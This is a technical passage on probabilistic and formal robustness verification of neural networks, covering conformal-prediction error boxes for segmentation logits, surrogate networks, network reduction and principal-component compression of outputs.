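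*Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the difference by which calibration samples each method discards. For each output, separate calibration discards the samples with the largest deviations. These can be different samples for different outputs, so the total can reach the number discarded per output times the number of outputs. In the CamVid setting, discarding just one sample per logit could leave all 8,000 calibration outputs outside the resulting box, while the maximum score with l = 7,999 leaves out one.

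### Why the plain box is loose

The box has to be wider when it covers more outputs, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Suppose that each logit follows a normal distribution. A single logit stays within 3.29 standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.999. For 8,294,400 independent logits to all stay within their intervals with the same probability, each interval has to extend to 6.44 standard deviations, about twice as far. If the logits are perfectly correlated, 3.29 is still enough. Calibration with the maximum score approaches the correct width in both cases, while the union bound gives 6.44 in both. The increase is larger when extreme deviations are more likely. For independent logits whose deviations follow an exponential distribution, the intervals grow by a factor of 3.3 instead of 2.

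The threshold thus benefits from correlation between the logits, but the region is still a box. Like the box around the slanted segment of sky and tree scores, it includes combinations that no altered image produces. The box is also symmetric about its centre, so if a logit usually stays near 0.7 and occasionally drops to 0.2, its interval also reaches up to 1.2. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) makes the same criticism of box-shaped regions, and notes that more flexible shapes usually take more computation. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces boxes with zonotopes, flat-sided shapes that can slant with the outputs.

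The other weakness is that a single factor R_l scales all the intervals, so the most erratic logit sets the margin for the rest. The scales τ_k reduce this problem. Without them the region would be a cube, and *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization* (2025) points out that the noisiest output would determine its width in every dimension. The scales correct for logits that usually vary by different amounts, but not for a logit whose rare large movements did not occur among the training outputs.

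The sky pixel from CamVid shows the effect. If the box is centred on the original scores and the scales for sky and tree are both 0.05, a threshold of 1 lets each of these logits move by 0.05, too little for tree to overtake sky. If a few erratic logits at the far edge of the image raise the threshold to 3, the half-widths become 0.15. Sky can then fall to 0.54 and tree can rise to 0.67, so the pixel becomes unknown although its own logits behave as before.

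The constant τ* can make this much worse. Suppose the average deviation is 0.1, which makes τ* one millionth, and some logit is constant across all the training outputs. If that logit then moves by 0.01 in two calibration samples, both samples have scores of at least 10,000. Rank 7,999 excludes only the largest score, so every interval in the image becomes at least 10,000 times as wide as it would be based on the training outputs alone. A larger τ* would prevent this but slightly widen the intervals for logits that barely vary. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) instead takes its scales from quantiles of the calibration deviations. Quantiles depend less on single extreme values than a maximum does, but the method's final region also grows by one common factor.

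Hashemi and colleagues give another reason for the looseness. Many distributions of the output y produce the same distribution of the score R, and the number of such distributions grows dramatically with the number of logits. They argue that conformal inference becomes overly conservative in high dimensions because it has to be valid for all of them. VeriVITAL's documentation includes both this argument and the point about shape.

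Covering many output distributions does not make the probability statement conservative. The threshold depends only on the scores, so all output distributions with the same score distribution get the same coverage. For continuous scores, that coverage follows the beta distribution with parameters l and m + 1 − l exactly, whether there are two logits or eight million. In a toy network with two outputs, where Hashemi and colleagues used m = 200,000 and l = 199,998, new outputs fell outside the plain box at a rate of 0.000013, close to the theoretical average of 3/200,001, or 0.000015. The guaranteed limit on this rate is higher, at 0.0001, because it must hold with high confidence. The gap would be the same with eight million logits.

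The extra distributions do affect how much volume the region wastes. The score keeps only the largest scaled deviation and not the direction in which the output moved, so the region has to include every direction, even those the network's outputs never take. This is the shape problem again, described in terms of distributions. Reducing the waste requires a region or a score that keeps more information about how the logits move together. More calibration samples would not help, because they only make the coverage more certain.

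The plain box can work even when a network has millions of logits. On Cityscapes, where the network returns 256 × 512 × 19 = 2,490,368 logits, Hashemi and colleagues found that the box gave approximately the same results as their surrogate method, and they used it because it was faster. It left between 0.064% and 0.076% of pixels uncertified, or roughly 84 to 99 of the 131,072 pixels in each output. The perturbations were small and random. The largest had a total length of 0.82, or about 0.0003 per value if it spreads evenly over the 6.3 million input values. Because the inputs were sampled uniformly from balls this small, the logits probably moved so little that even a loose box rarely closed the gap between the best class and the runner-up. The plain box becomes a problem when the perturbation moves the logits by amounts comparable to those gaps.

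## Trained surrogate networks and bounds on their error

The plain box has to cover all the variation in the network's outputs. If a simpler function g reproduces most of that variation, the calibrated box only has to cover the rest. Hashemi, Johnson and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) use a small trained neural network as g.

### The inclusion argument

The argument combines a set R_g that contains g(x) for every x in the perturbation set I with an error box B that contains q(x) = f(x) − g(x) with coverage 1 − ε. Take any altered image whose error lies in B. Its output f(x) = g(x) + q(x) is a point of R_g plus a point of B, which makes it a member of the Minkowski sum. Therefore

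$$q(x) \in B \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in R_g \oplus B, \qquad \Pr[f(x) \in R_g \oplus B] \ge \Pr[q(x) \in B]$$

The inequality holds for each calibration set separately. Whenever a calibration set gives the error box B a coverage of at least 1 − ε, the sum has at least that coverage too, so the confidence for the box also applies to the sum. The statement about g adds no chance of failure because it holds for every altered image. The error doesn't need to be independent of g(x). The sum's true coverage can exceed the box's, since an output may land inside the sum even when its error lies outside B.

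The analyst has to fix g before drawing the calibration set, but the guarantee holds regardless of how g was trained. Hashemi and colleagues allow the training inputs to come from a different distribution over I, for example one that favours extreme coefficients. Only the calibration inputs have to follow the distribution for which the guarantee is stated.

The plain box is a special case of this method in which g returns the mean training output for every input. R_g is then a single point and the error is the deviation from the mean, so the Minkowski sum is the plain box.

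Calibration sizes the error box just as it sizes the plain box, with errors in place of outputs. If c_q is the average error on the samples that set the scales, the box is

$$B = \{\, c_q + e \;:\; -\sigma_k \le e(k) \le \sigma_k \ \text{ for every } k = 1, \dots, n \,\}$$

Each coordinate of e can vary independently between −σ_k and +σ_k, so the possible errors form a box. One formula in the clipping-block paper instead uses nonnegative weights that sum to one, which describes a simplex, such as a segment or triangle. For two logits with half-widths 0.03 and 0.05, weighting the half-widths this way gives only the segment from (0.03, 0) to (0, 0.05), which does not contain zero error. This looks like a slip in notation, because the paper's inequalities for the individual logits describe the box correctly.

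### Building the surrogate

A CamVid image has about two million colour values, but the perturbation set uses only the r coefficients λ. Once the analyst has fixed the original image and the noise images, λ determines the altered image and hence the output. The surrogate can therefore take λ as its input and ignore the pixels. VeriVITAL describes the construction, which comes down to these steps:

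1. Draw random coefficient vectors, build the altered images and run the original network on each to get the training outputs.
2. Compress each output y from n logits to N numbers, v = Aᵀy, where the columns of A are the N directions along which the outputs vary most.
3. Train a small ReLU network g₂ to predict v from λ. The complete surrogate is g(x) = A g₂(λ).
4. Pass the box of permitted coefficients through g₂ as a star set, then multiply the result by A. This gives R_g.
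5. Draw the calibration set, compute f(x) − A g₂(λ) for each sample over all n logits, and size the error box.
6. Add the box to R_g.

The verifier in step 4 analyses a network with r inputs and N outputs, and does not use the original network's hidden layers. It may over-approximate at unstable ReLUs in g₂, which makes R_g larger but still valid. Multiplying by A adds no further over-approximation, because a linear map takes a star set exactly to another star set.

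The error in step 5 has two parts:

$$q(x) = \big(f(x) - AA^{\top} f(x)\big) + A\big(A^{\top} f(x) - g_2(\lambda)\big)$$

The first bracket is the residual, the part of the output that the N directions cannot express. It would remain even if training were perfect. The second bracket comes from g₂'s errors in predicting the compressed output. Calibration doesn't need to separate the two because the box covers their sum.

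The scales τ_k for the error should come from samples that were not used in training. A surrogate that has memorised its training samples has tiny errors on them, so scales taken from those errors are a poor guide to which logits it predicts badly on new inputs, and the threshold has to be very large to compensate. In a two-output toy example with the clipping block, Hashemi and colleagues used 4,000 samples to build the surrogate and another 10,000 for the scales.

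### Linear and ReLU surrogates in NNV 3.0

NNV 3.0 lets the user choose between a ReLU surrogate and a linear one. A linear surrogate has no unstable neurons, so the verifier can compute its reachable set exactly. NNV's user guide for this feature, *Conformal Prediction Setup*, recommends the linear surrogate for networks that behave almost linearly over the perturbation set and the ReLU surrogate for highly nonlinear ones.

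Suppose a single coefficient λ runs from 0 to 1. One pixel's sky score stays at 0.70 until λ reaches 0.5 and then falls steadily to 0.50 at λ = 1. The straight line with the smallest maximum error is 0.75 − 0.2λ, which misses by up to 0.05 in either direction. Its values run from 0.55 to 0.75, so adding the error box gives a range of 0.50 to 0.80, although the true score never exceeds 0.70. A surrogate with one ReLU can match the score exactly, which gives the true range of 0.50 to 0.70.

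NNV's default coverage and confidence are both 0.99. At that setting the set may miss one altered image in a hundred, a much weaker guarantee than the 0.9999 of the first segmentation paper. It also requires far fewer runs. If the largest score serves as the threshold, 459 calibration samples are enough, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. NNV calculates the sample sizes from the requested coverage and confidence. The guide's example script trains a linear surrogate on a CPU for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001, but these values are not defaults.

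The *Semantic Segmentation* page of NNV's documentation lists running times for probabilistic verification of large networks. An M2NIST network with 6.8 million parameters took 5.4 minutes at a coverage of 0.9999. At a coverage of 0.999, the lung X-ray network took 4 minutes and the retinal-scan network took 3.75. With the clipping block, Hashemi and colleagues averaged 5.6 and 9.8 minutes on lung X-ray and retinal-scan networks with the same names and sizes. The perturbations and hardware may differ, so these figures don't show which surrogate is faster.

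### When a poor surrogate is worse than none

The surrogate's benefit depends on how its errors compare with the movement of the outputs themselves. For a single logit, the plain box has a half-width of τ_k R_l. The surrogate method gives roughly

$$w_k + \tau_k^{q} R_l^{q}$$

where w_k is half the range of that logit within R_g, and the superscript q marks the scale and threshold calculated from errors. The plain box multiplies the logit's whole movement by the threshold, while the surrogate method multiplies only the error.

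The sky pixel from the earlier example has scores of 0.6923 for sky and 0.5236 for tree, with scales of 0.05 and a threshold of 3. The plain box lets each score move by 0.15, so the pixel is unknown. If a surrogate reproduces the same movement of 0.05 with an error scale of 0.005 and the same threshold, each score can move by 0.05 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.065. Sky then stays above 0.627 and tree below 0.589, so the pixel is robust if the other classes also stay below sky.

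If the surrogate is poor, with an error scale of 0.04, each score can move by 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17, which is more than the plain box allows. At a threshold of 3, the surrogate helps only if its error scale is less than two thirds of the output scale. The coverage is valid in all three cases, so Hashemi and colleagues describe the set from a low-fidelity surrogate as correct but conservative.

Surrogates can also help verify machine controllers. In a poster, Ruchkin (2024) presents work with Yuang Geng and others on approximating a controller that takes high-dimensional inputs with one that takes low-dimensional inputs. They compute the reachable set of the simpler system with the tool POLAR, then enlarge it by a statistical bound on the discrepancy between the two. They tested this on standard control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. Ruchkin warns that verification can fail because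 of huge over-approximation and the poor performance of the low-dimensional controller. The enlarged set can then overlap the unsafe region even when the original system never enters it.

### Too many coefficients

The trained surrogate works best when r is small. In the clipping-block paper, Hashemi and colleagues say they abandoned it because they could not keep its fidelity high as r grew, NNV ran out of memory, and the method handled only box-shaped perturbations.

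Even a linear surrogate can need many training runs. For each of its N outputs, it has one weight per coefficient and a constant. The attack that darkens 6% of a CamVid image has r = 124,416 coefficients, so determining the weights takes at least 124,417 runs of the network. The clipping-block experiments use 4,000 training runs per image. Even if the network's response were exactly linear, infinitely many sets of weights would fit those runs perfectly. The smallest such weights would capture only about 3% of the variance in a new output on average, because 4,000 samples span about 3% of the dimensions. More runs would help, but they take time. The CamVid experiments took 18.3 minutes for 12,000 training and calibration runs and all other steps. At that pace, 124,417 runs would take about three hours per image.

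A ReLU surrogate needs even more parameters. A first layer of only 100 neurons has 12.4 million weights, about as many as the whole BiSeNet network that the surrogate is meant to simplify.

Memory becomes a problem when the verifier calculates R_g. A star set for the coefficient box has one direction per coefficient, so its direction matrix is r × r. Stored in full at four bytes per entry, the matrix takes 62 gigabytes, although nearly all of its entries are zero. Each unstable neuron adds another direction, along with constraints that can involve every coefficient. The linear programs that bound the neurons also have more than 100,000 variables.

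The restriction to boxes arises because star sets use linear constraints, which describe flat-sided shapes. Many attacks instead limit the total length of the perturbation (its ℓ₂ norm), which makes the perturbation set a ball. An analyst can enclose the ball in a box, but in high dimensions most of the box lies outside the ball. The corners of the smallest box around an r-dimensional ball are √r times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For noise on a whole CamVid image, r is 2,073,600 and √r is 1,440, so R_g would have to include images up to 1,440 times as far from the original as the attacker can reach.

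VeriVITAL's documentation says that for very high perturbation dimensions the method falls back to the plain box.

### Replacing the camera

Some verifiers use a trained surrogate to keep the number of inputs small from the start. A car that brakes based on camera images is hard to verify because nobody can write down the set of images that the camera might produce 20 metres behind another vehicle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz et al., 2021) replaces the camera with a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images. The generator takes the state of the system, such as the distance to the obstacle, and a few latent variables that represent everything else in the scene. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network that maps these few inputs to a control command.

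The method of Katz and colleagues divides the possible states into a grid. For each cell, a verifier bounds the control command, calculates the range of possible next states and marks every cell that this range touches. Repeating the calculation from the marked cells gives an estimate of the states that the system can reach later. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024, published at AAAI 2025), Cai, Fan and Bak identify two reasons why this estimate is too large. The method uses separate ranges for the state and the command, which ignores that the command depends on the state. It also rounds outward to whole cells at every step, which adds states that the system cannot reach.

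Cai and colleagues address the first problem by analysing the equations of motion together with the network, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly. To reduce the rounding, they chain two or three time steps into one larger network and round only at the end. For an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, the old method found 661 of 16,384 cells reachable. Attaching the equations to the network as an extra layer failed here because the verifier's first rough bounds on a tangent function were infinite. They instead computed the network's exact output as star sets and passed these through a linear approximation of the equations, with a margin for the approximation error. This reduced the count to 383, and chaining two steps reduced it to 240.

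Rounding to whole grid cells limited what could be proved about the braking system. The grid has 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. In the slowest row, the car moves at most 0.015 metres in a time step of 0.05 seconds, but the verifier rounds this up to a whole cell. The reachable set therefore advances one cell per step until it includes a collision. Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe when they analysed one step at a time. They proved 384 cells safe with two steps at a time and 2,669 with three. Simulations found 3,463 unsafe cells, which left 3,868 undecided. When the controller acted 5 times per second instead of 20, simulations found slightly more unsafe cells, but only 3.5% of the grid remained undecided because the car moved further between roundings.

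Longer chains would reduce the rounding further, but each extra step adds another copy of the generator and controller and another set of latent variables. Analyzing more than three steps took too long on the braking system. That system's generator was also small by current standards, although the transformer version produced 24 times as many pixels as the generator in the earlier work.

Unlike the segmentation method, this method has no error box. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. Katz and colleagues measure the generator's quality by finding the closest image it can produce to each training image, but these distances describe only the training images, and the verifier does not add them to the reachable set. The guarantee therefore does not cover real images that the generator cannot produce.

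### Errors bounded by proof

Other methods simplify the original network and prove a bound on the resulting error. The bound holds for every altered image and doesn't rely on samples or a probability distribution. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) merges hidden neurons whose outputs barely change over the perturbation set. For example, sigmoid neurons output values between 0 and 1, and for a given image many of them stay very close to 0 or 1.

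The verifier works through the network layer by layer. Before it passes a set through the next pair of layers, it quickly calculates a range for each neuron from separate intervals. It then groups neurons whose whole range lies within a tolerance δ of a common value y into what Ladner and Althoff call a merge bucket. It deletes these neurons and their weights, and expands the next layer's constant terms to include every contribution the neurons could have made.

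Suppose that two neurons have ranges of 0.97 to 0.99 and 0.98 to 1.00, and that a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Their contributions of 1.94 to 1.98 and −1.00 to −0.98 add up to 0.94 to 1.00. The verifier removes both neurons and adds this interval to the next neuron's constant term. For any altered image, the two neurons' combined contribution lies in the interval, so the reduced network's output set contains the original's. If the reduced network's output set contains no unsafe output, the original network is also safe.

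The interval is often wider than necessary because it ignores how the merged neurons move together. If the two neurons in the example always rise and fall by the same amount, their true contribution runs only from 0.96 to 0.98. Fidelity therefore affects this method as it does the sampling method. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 200 neurons, a tolerance of 0.1 left 24% of the neurons, but verification with the reduced network succeeded on only 69% of the images verified with the original. With a tolerance of 0.005, 42% of the neurons remained and verification succeeded on all of those images. Ladner and Althoff also point to an earlier reduction method that shrank aircraft collision-avoidance networks to ten neurons. Its output sets had a radius of up to 10¹⁷, too large to verify the specifications.

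The program sets the tolerance automatically. It first tries a drastic reduction, and each time the proof fails it keeps more neurons, returning to the original network if necessary. On three classifiers of handwritten digits, Ladner and Althoff kept between 5% and 15% of the neurons on average and still verified every image. The method also merges similar neighbouring input pixels. For one convolutional network, this cut 784 inputs to 28 on average and reduced the computation time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

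These gains come from smaller inputs and hidden layers. The proof requires the network's weights, whereas the sampling method only requires running the network. Merging leaves the number of outputs unchanged, so a reduced CamVid network would still return 8,294,400 logits.

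## Reducing the outputs to principal components

The logits of a CamVid network are correlated, since darkening a patch of road changes the scores of many neighbouring pixels at once. If most of the variation follows a few patterns, an analyst can replace each output with a short list of numbers, one per pattern. Both of the Vanderbilt group's surrogates, the clipping block and the small trained network, need this step.

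### Directions of greatest variance

The t training outputs form a cloud of t points in n-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud spreads out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to it, and so on. Let c be the mean of the training outputs and a a vector of length one. Output y_j lies at position aᵀ(y_j − c) along a, and the variance of these positions is

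$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\big(a^{\top}(y_j-c)\big)^2 = a^{\top} S\, a, \qquad S=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}(y_j-c)(y_j-c)^{\top}$$

S is the n × n covariance matrix. The direction that maximises the variance is an eigenvector of S, a vector that S scales without turning. The scaling factor, or eigenvalue, equals the variance along that direction. The N eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the principal components and form the columns of A.

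An example with two pixels and two classes has only four logits, so it is small enough to check by hand. The perturbation has a single coefficient s between −1 and 1, and the network returns (4 + s, 3 + s, 5 + s, 1 − s), where the first two scores belong to the first pixel and the last two to the second. Five training outputs have the mean (4, 3, 5, 1), which is also the output at s = 0.

| s | Output | Output minus mean | Compressed value |
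|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (3, 2, 4, 2) | (−1, −1, −1, 1) | −2 |
| −0.5 | (3.5, 2.5, 4.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | −1 |
| 0 | (4, 3, 5, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.5 | (4.5, 3.5, 5.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| 1 | (5, 4, 6, 0) | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 |

Every centred output is a multiple of (1, 1, 1, −1). That vector has length 2, so the principal component is a = (1, 1, 1, −1)/2, and the compressed value is v = aᵀ(y − c) = 2s. The variance is 2 along a and zero in every direction orthogonal to a, so the single number v reproduces all four logits exactly. In a real network the outputs curve and spread in many directions, so some residual remains.

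### Deflation

For CamVid, the matrix S would have about 69 trillion entries and take 275 terabytes. Hashemi and colleagues therefore never build it, and instead train the directions one at a time:

1. Copy the training outputs into working points z₁ to z_t, and start with an empty matrix A.
2. Treat the n entries of a unit vector a as trainable parameters, and use stochastic gradient ascent to maximise J(a), the average of (aᵀz_j)² over the working points.
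3. Append a to A as a new column.
4. Subtract from each working point its component along a, so that z_j becomes z_j − (aᵀz_j)a.
5. Return to step 2 until A has N columns.

Evaluating J takes one inner product per working point and doesn't require computing S. The slope of J also takes little computation, because it is a weighted sum of the working points. Step 4, the deflation, removes the points' spread along the direction just found, so the next round of ascent finds the direction of greatest remaining spread. In the example, after the mean is subtracted, a single round finds (1, 1, 1, −1)/2, and step 4 moves all five points to zero.

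Hashemi and colleagues, citing a 2008 paper by Mackey on deflation methods, state that each round has one global maximum, one global minimum and n − 2 saddle points, and that this guarantees convergence to the maximum. The slope of J along the unit sphere is zero exactly at the eigenvectors, so their count is correct if all n eigenvalues differ and a and −a count as one point. The sign of a doesn't affect the surrogate, because AAᵀy is the same for either sign.

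In this application the eigenvalues cannot all differ. The 4,000 training outputs span at most 4,000 dimensions, so at least 8,290,400 eigenvalues are zero. Every direction at right angles to all the outputs is a minimum, and at most 3,999 saddle directions remain, far fewer than n − 2. The conclusion still mostly holds because it requires only that there are no false maxima. Suppose a is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, smaller than the largest eigenvalue λ₁. Tilting a by an angle θ towards the top eigenvector changes J to λcos²θ + λ₁sin²θ, which is larger than λ, so J can always be increased from such a point. If the two largest eigenvalues are equal, J reaches its maximum on a circle of directions.

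A finite run of stochastic ascent is not guaranteed to find the top principal direction exactly. Stochastic ascent estimates the slope from a few outputs at each step, so a run with a constant step size keeps jittering around the maximum. The speed of convergence depends on the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first. With very large steps computed on all the training outputs, each step multiplies the misalignment with the top direction by that ratio, so reducing it a thousandfold takes 10 steps at a ratio of 0.5 and 687 at 0.99. A random starting vector also has about 99.95% of its squared length outside the space that the training outputs span, and the ascent has to remove all of it. Starting from one of the outputs would avoid that.

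Stopping early does less harm than it appears from these numbers. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a mixture of their directions captures almost as much variance as the better one, and the next round captures most of the variance the mixture missed. The loss matters mainly for the last column, because no round follows it.

### The missing mean

The printed algorithm starts from the raw outputs without subtracting their mean. Hashemi and colleagues describe J as the variance, but for raw outputs it is

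$$J(a) = \text{variance along } a + (a^{\top}c)^2$$

Logits are often several units from zero and may move by only a few hundredths. The squared mean then dominates J, and the first direction is almost parallel to the mean output. In the four-logit example, the first uncentred direction is (0.56, 0.43, 0.70, 0.12), and the mean scaled to length one is (0.56, 0.42, 0.70, 0.14).

With only that one direction, the surrogate is poor. As s runs from −1 to 1, the residual of the fourth logit moves by 1.19 either way, although the logit itself moves by only 1. A second direction reduces the residual to zero. One extra direction is always enough to make up for the missing centring, because the mean and N centred directions together span at most N + 1 dimensions. With dozens of directions, leaving out the centring makes little difference.

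Centring the outputs before training A would make that column unnecessary, with no other change to the method. The surrogate formula does not add the mean back, so every error would contain the same constant vector, but the error box is centred on the average error, which accounts for any constant. In the example, the surrogate aaᵀy differs from the true output by (1.25, 0.25, 2.25, 3.75) for every s, so the box needs a shifted centre but no width.

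The guarantee also holds when the directions are badly trained, because calibration measures whatever A fails to express. Even a matrix of random directions would give a valid guarantee, with an error box about as wide as the plain box or wider. Columns that are not orthogonal do more damage. If a direction a appeared twice in A, AAᵀy would double the movement along a, and the error would be as large as the movement itself. Deflation removes earlier directions from the working points but not from the random vector that starts the next round, so an unfinished ascent can leave some overlap. Making the columns orthogonal after training would remove this overlap with little extra computation.

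### Exact components from a small matrix

Hashemi and colleagues use deflation because, they say, principal component analysis does not scale to high-dimensional spaces. That is true of methods that build the n × n covariance matrix, but the number of outputs here is only 4,000. Let Z be the matrix whose t columns are the centred outputs. The matrix G = ZᵀZ has just t rows and t columns, and each entry is the inner product of two outputs. If w is a unit eigenvector of G with eigenvalue μ > 0, then

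$$ZZ^{\top}(Zw) = Z(Gw) = \mu\,(Zw)$$

so Zw is an eigenvector of ZZᵀ, which is t times the covariance matrix. Dividing by √μ gives it length one, and the variance along it is μ/t. Engineers know this as the method of snapshots.

In the four-logit example, the inner product of outputs i and j is 4sᵢsⱼ. The 5 × 5 matrix of these products has one nonzero eigenvalue, μ = 10, with unit eigenvector w = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2)/√10. The weighted sum Zw/√10 is (1, 1, 1, −1)/2, the same direction as before, and the variance along it is 10/5 = 2.

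For the three networks in the clipping-block experiments, the sizes with t = 4,000 are as follows, at four bytes per number.

| Images | Cloud of training outputs | n × n covariance matrix | Multiply-adds for the t × t matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCTA-500 retinal scans | 1.5 GB | 34 GB | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| Lung X-rays | 4.2 GB | 275 GB | 4.2 × 10¹² |
| CamVid street scenes | 133 GB | 275 TB | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |

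Hashemi and colleagues used a machine with 512 gigabytes of main memory, which can hold the CamVid cloud, and 48 gigabytes of GPU memory, which cannot. A program can split the logits into blocks, compute the inner products for each block on the GPU and add up the results. At five trillion multiply-adds per second, a realistic rate for a modern GPU, the arithmetic takes about 27 seconds. Computing the eigenvectors of the resulting 4,000 × 4,000 matrix takes seconds more, and one further pass through the cloud gives A. Computing exact components is therefore practical, since the whole analysis of a CamVid image takes 18.3 minutes.

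The exact method may even take less work than deflation. One gradient step on the full cloud needs 2tn multiply-adds, or 66 billion, so computing the matrix G takes as much work as 2,000 steps. For 100 directions, deflation would use that much work in only 20 steps per direction. Deflation takes less work if N is very small or if small batches of outputs are enough to find the directions. It can also stop after any column, whereas the exact method does nearly all its work before producing the first one.

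The exact method squares the data in G, which also squares the range of its values, so in 32-bit arithmetic a direction whose spread is below roughly a four-thousandth of the largest can disappear into rounding error. Adding up the inner products in 64-bit arithmetic fixes this. Centring partly fixes it too, since the mean is often by far the largest component of the raw outputs.

Randomised singular value decomposition takes less computation than either. To find 100 directions, the program first forms about 110 random weighted sums of the training outputs. Patterns with a large variance dominate these sums, so together the sums nearly span the leading principal components. The program makes the sums orthogonal, expresses every output in these 110 coordinates, and runs ordinary principal component analysis on that small table. The two passes through the training outputs take 7.3 trillion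 multiply-adds, about an eighteenth as many as computing G. The accuracy is good when the variances fall off quickly, and extra passes improve it when they do not. The program can add each output to the sums as the network returns it, which takes 3.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 133. The second pass needs the outputs again, but at the speed of the CamVid experiments, running the network another 4,000 times would take at most six minutes.

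### How many directions to keep

Hashemi and colleagues require only that the number of directions, N, be much smaller than the number of outputs, n, and their paper does not give the value of N behind its results. NNV's documentation doesn't give it either. VeriVITAL's *reachOptions Reference* lists six settings for probabilistic verification, none of which controls the number of directions, and the N and N_dir in NNV's user guide are sample sizes.

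Each extra direction shortens the residual or leaves it unchanged, and takes only 33 megabytes to store for CamVid. But it also gives a trained surrogate one more number to predict, and it reduces the total squared error only if the surrogate predicts that number better than always guessing its average would. With the clipping block, an extra coordinate can increase but never reduce the distance from the compressed output to the hull of compressed training outputs.

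The training outputs are a bad guide for choosing N. With N = 4,000, the directions reproduce all 4,000 training outputs exactly, but a new output can still have a component outside the space they span. An analyst should compare values of N on fresh samples, which can be the same samples used to set the scales τ_k. The analyst must not use the calibration set to choose N, for the same reason that it cannot be used to train the surrogate.

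A small N works if the outputs vary along only a few directions. With one coefficient and a nearly linear response, a single centred direction is enough, as in the four-logit example. If all 124,416 coefficients of the CamVid darkening attack affected the output equally and in separate directions, 100 directions would capture less than 0.1% of the variance of a new output. A real network responds more strongly to some changes than to others, so the share captured should be higher, but Hashemi and colleagues do not report it.

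Variance is also an imperfect measure of how much a movement affects the labels. Suppose that one pattern of alteration moves all 8,294,400 logits by 0.05, and another moves only the 2,400 logits of a pedestrian covering 200 pixels, but by 1. The squared length of the movement is 20,736 for the first pattern and 2,400 for the second, so principal component analysis ranks the first well above the second, although a shift of 0.05 rarely changes a label and a shift of 1 often does. If N is too small to include the second pattern, the pedestrian's movement ends up in the residual, and the surrogate is no better than the plain box for those pixels. Dividing each logit by its typical gap to the runner-up before the analysis would give such pixels more weight. This changes only A, so the guarantee would be unaffected.

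### Rotating the error box

Principal components can also improve the error box. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) does this for dynamical systems such as drones. The surrogate is a set of small ReLU networks that predict the random trajectory a simulator produces from an initial state.

In an earlier version of the method, the error box had its centre at zero and its sides parallel to the axes. The new version calculates the mean and covariance matrix of the prediction errors on the training trajectories and takes all the eigenvectors V of that matrix. It expresses each error e in the new coordinates,

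$$\rho = V^{\top}(e - \bar e), \qquad R = \max_{j} \frac{|\rho_j|}{\omega_j}$$

where ē is the mean error and ω_j is the largest |ρ_j| among the training trajectories. Conformal inference on R then gives a box whose sides follow the principal components. Nothing is thrown away, since V has as many columns as the error has entries. If two errors always rise and fall together, the rotated box is a thin slanted strip without the empty corners.

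Such a rotation takes little compute because it works on short pieces of the trajectory. In all three experiments, each time step had its own predictor and covariance matrix, which was 12 × 12 for a quadcopter and 27 × 27 for a car's powertrain. The maximum in R runs over all the time steps, so the guarantee covers the whole trajectory at once.

| | Hovering quadcopter | Quadcopter visiting several goals | Powertrain |
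|---|---|---|---|
| State dimensions | 12 | 12 | 27 |
| Time steps covered | 100 | 4,501 | 4,000 |
| Numbers per trajectory | 1,200 | 54,012 | 108,000 |
| Training trajectories | 42,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Calibration trajectories | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Target coverage | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.95 |
| Time to compute the error box | 2 seconds | 117 seconds | 142 seconds |

A powertrain trajectory thus contains more numbers than the retinal-scan network has logits. For the two longer trajectories, Hashemi and colleagues trained a predictor only for every tenth time step and interpolated between them.

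The powertrain experiment also allows for a difference between the simulator and the real system, whose noise has a covariance 20% larger. Hashemi and colleagues bound the resulting shift in the scores at a total variation of 0.04, meaning that the probability of any event changes by at most 0.04. To compensate, their formula raises the rank of the threshold among the 10,000 scores from 9,501 to 9,902. The coverage in this study is an average over calibration sets, with no separate confidence level for any single set. For the quadcopters, the formula selects the largest of the 20,000 scores, and by the binomial calculation, the true coverage falls below 0.9999 for about 14% of calibration sets.

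Hashemi and colleagues compared their method with the earlier one only on the hovering quadcopter. Plots of the 12 state components show tighter bounds, which they attribute partly to the rotated box and partly to smaller predictors that NNV could analyse exactly. They did not test the two changes separately, so it is unknown how much the principal components alone tighten the bounds.

A full rotation is infeasible for segmentation because V would be as large as the 275-terabyte covariance matrix. The outputs could still be rotated in short pieces, with a pixel in place of a time step. CamVid would need 691,200 matrices of size 12 × 12, or 398 megabytes in total. The slanted boxes could then represent how a pixel's sky and tree errors rise together. As with the hull, only a verifier that compares the two scores jointly would benefit.

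## Projecting outputs onto the convex hull of samples

The clipping block replaces each output of the original network with the nearest point in the convex hull of the training outputs. Every clipped output lies in the hull, so the analyst has a reachable set for the surrogate without analysing any network. A trained surrogate, by contrast, has to learn how the outputs depend on the perturbation coefficients, and a verifier then has to analyse it. Both steps become impractical with 124,416 coefficients.

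### The linear program

Hashemi and colleagues first compress each training output to N numbers, v_j = Aᵀy_j. For a fresh output y, they compute v = Aᵀy and search for the weighted average of v₁ to v_t that lies closest to v. They measure closeness by the largest error in any coordinate, which turns the search into a linear program:

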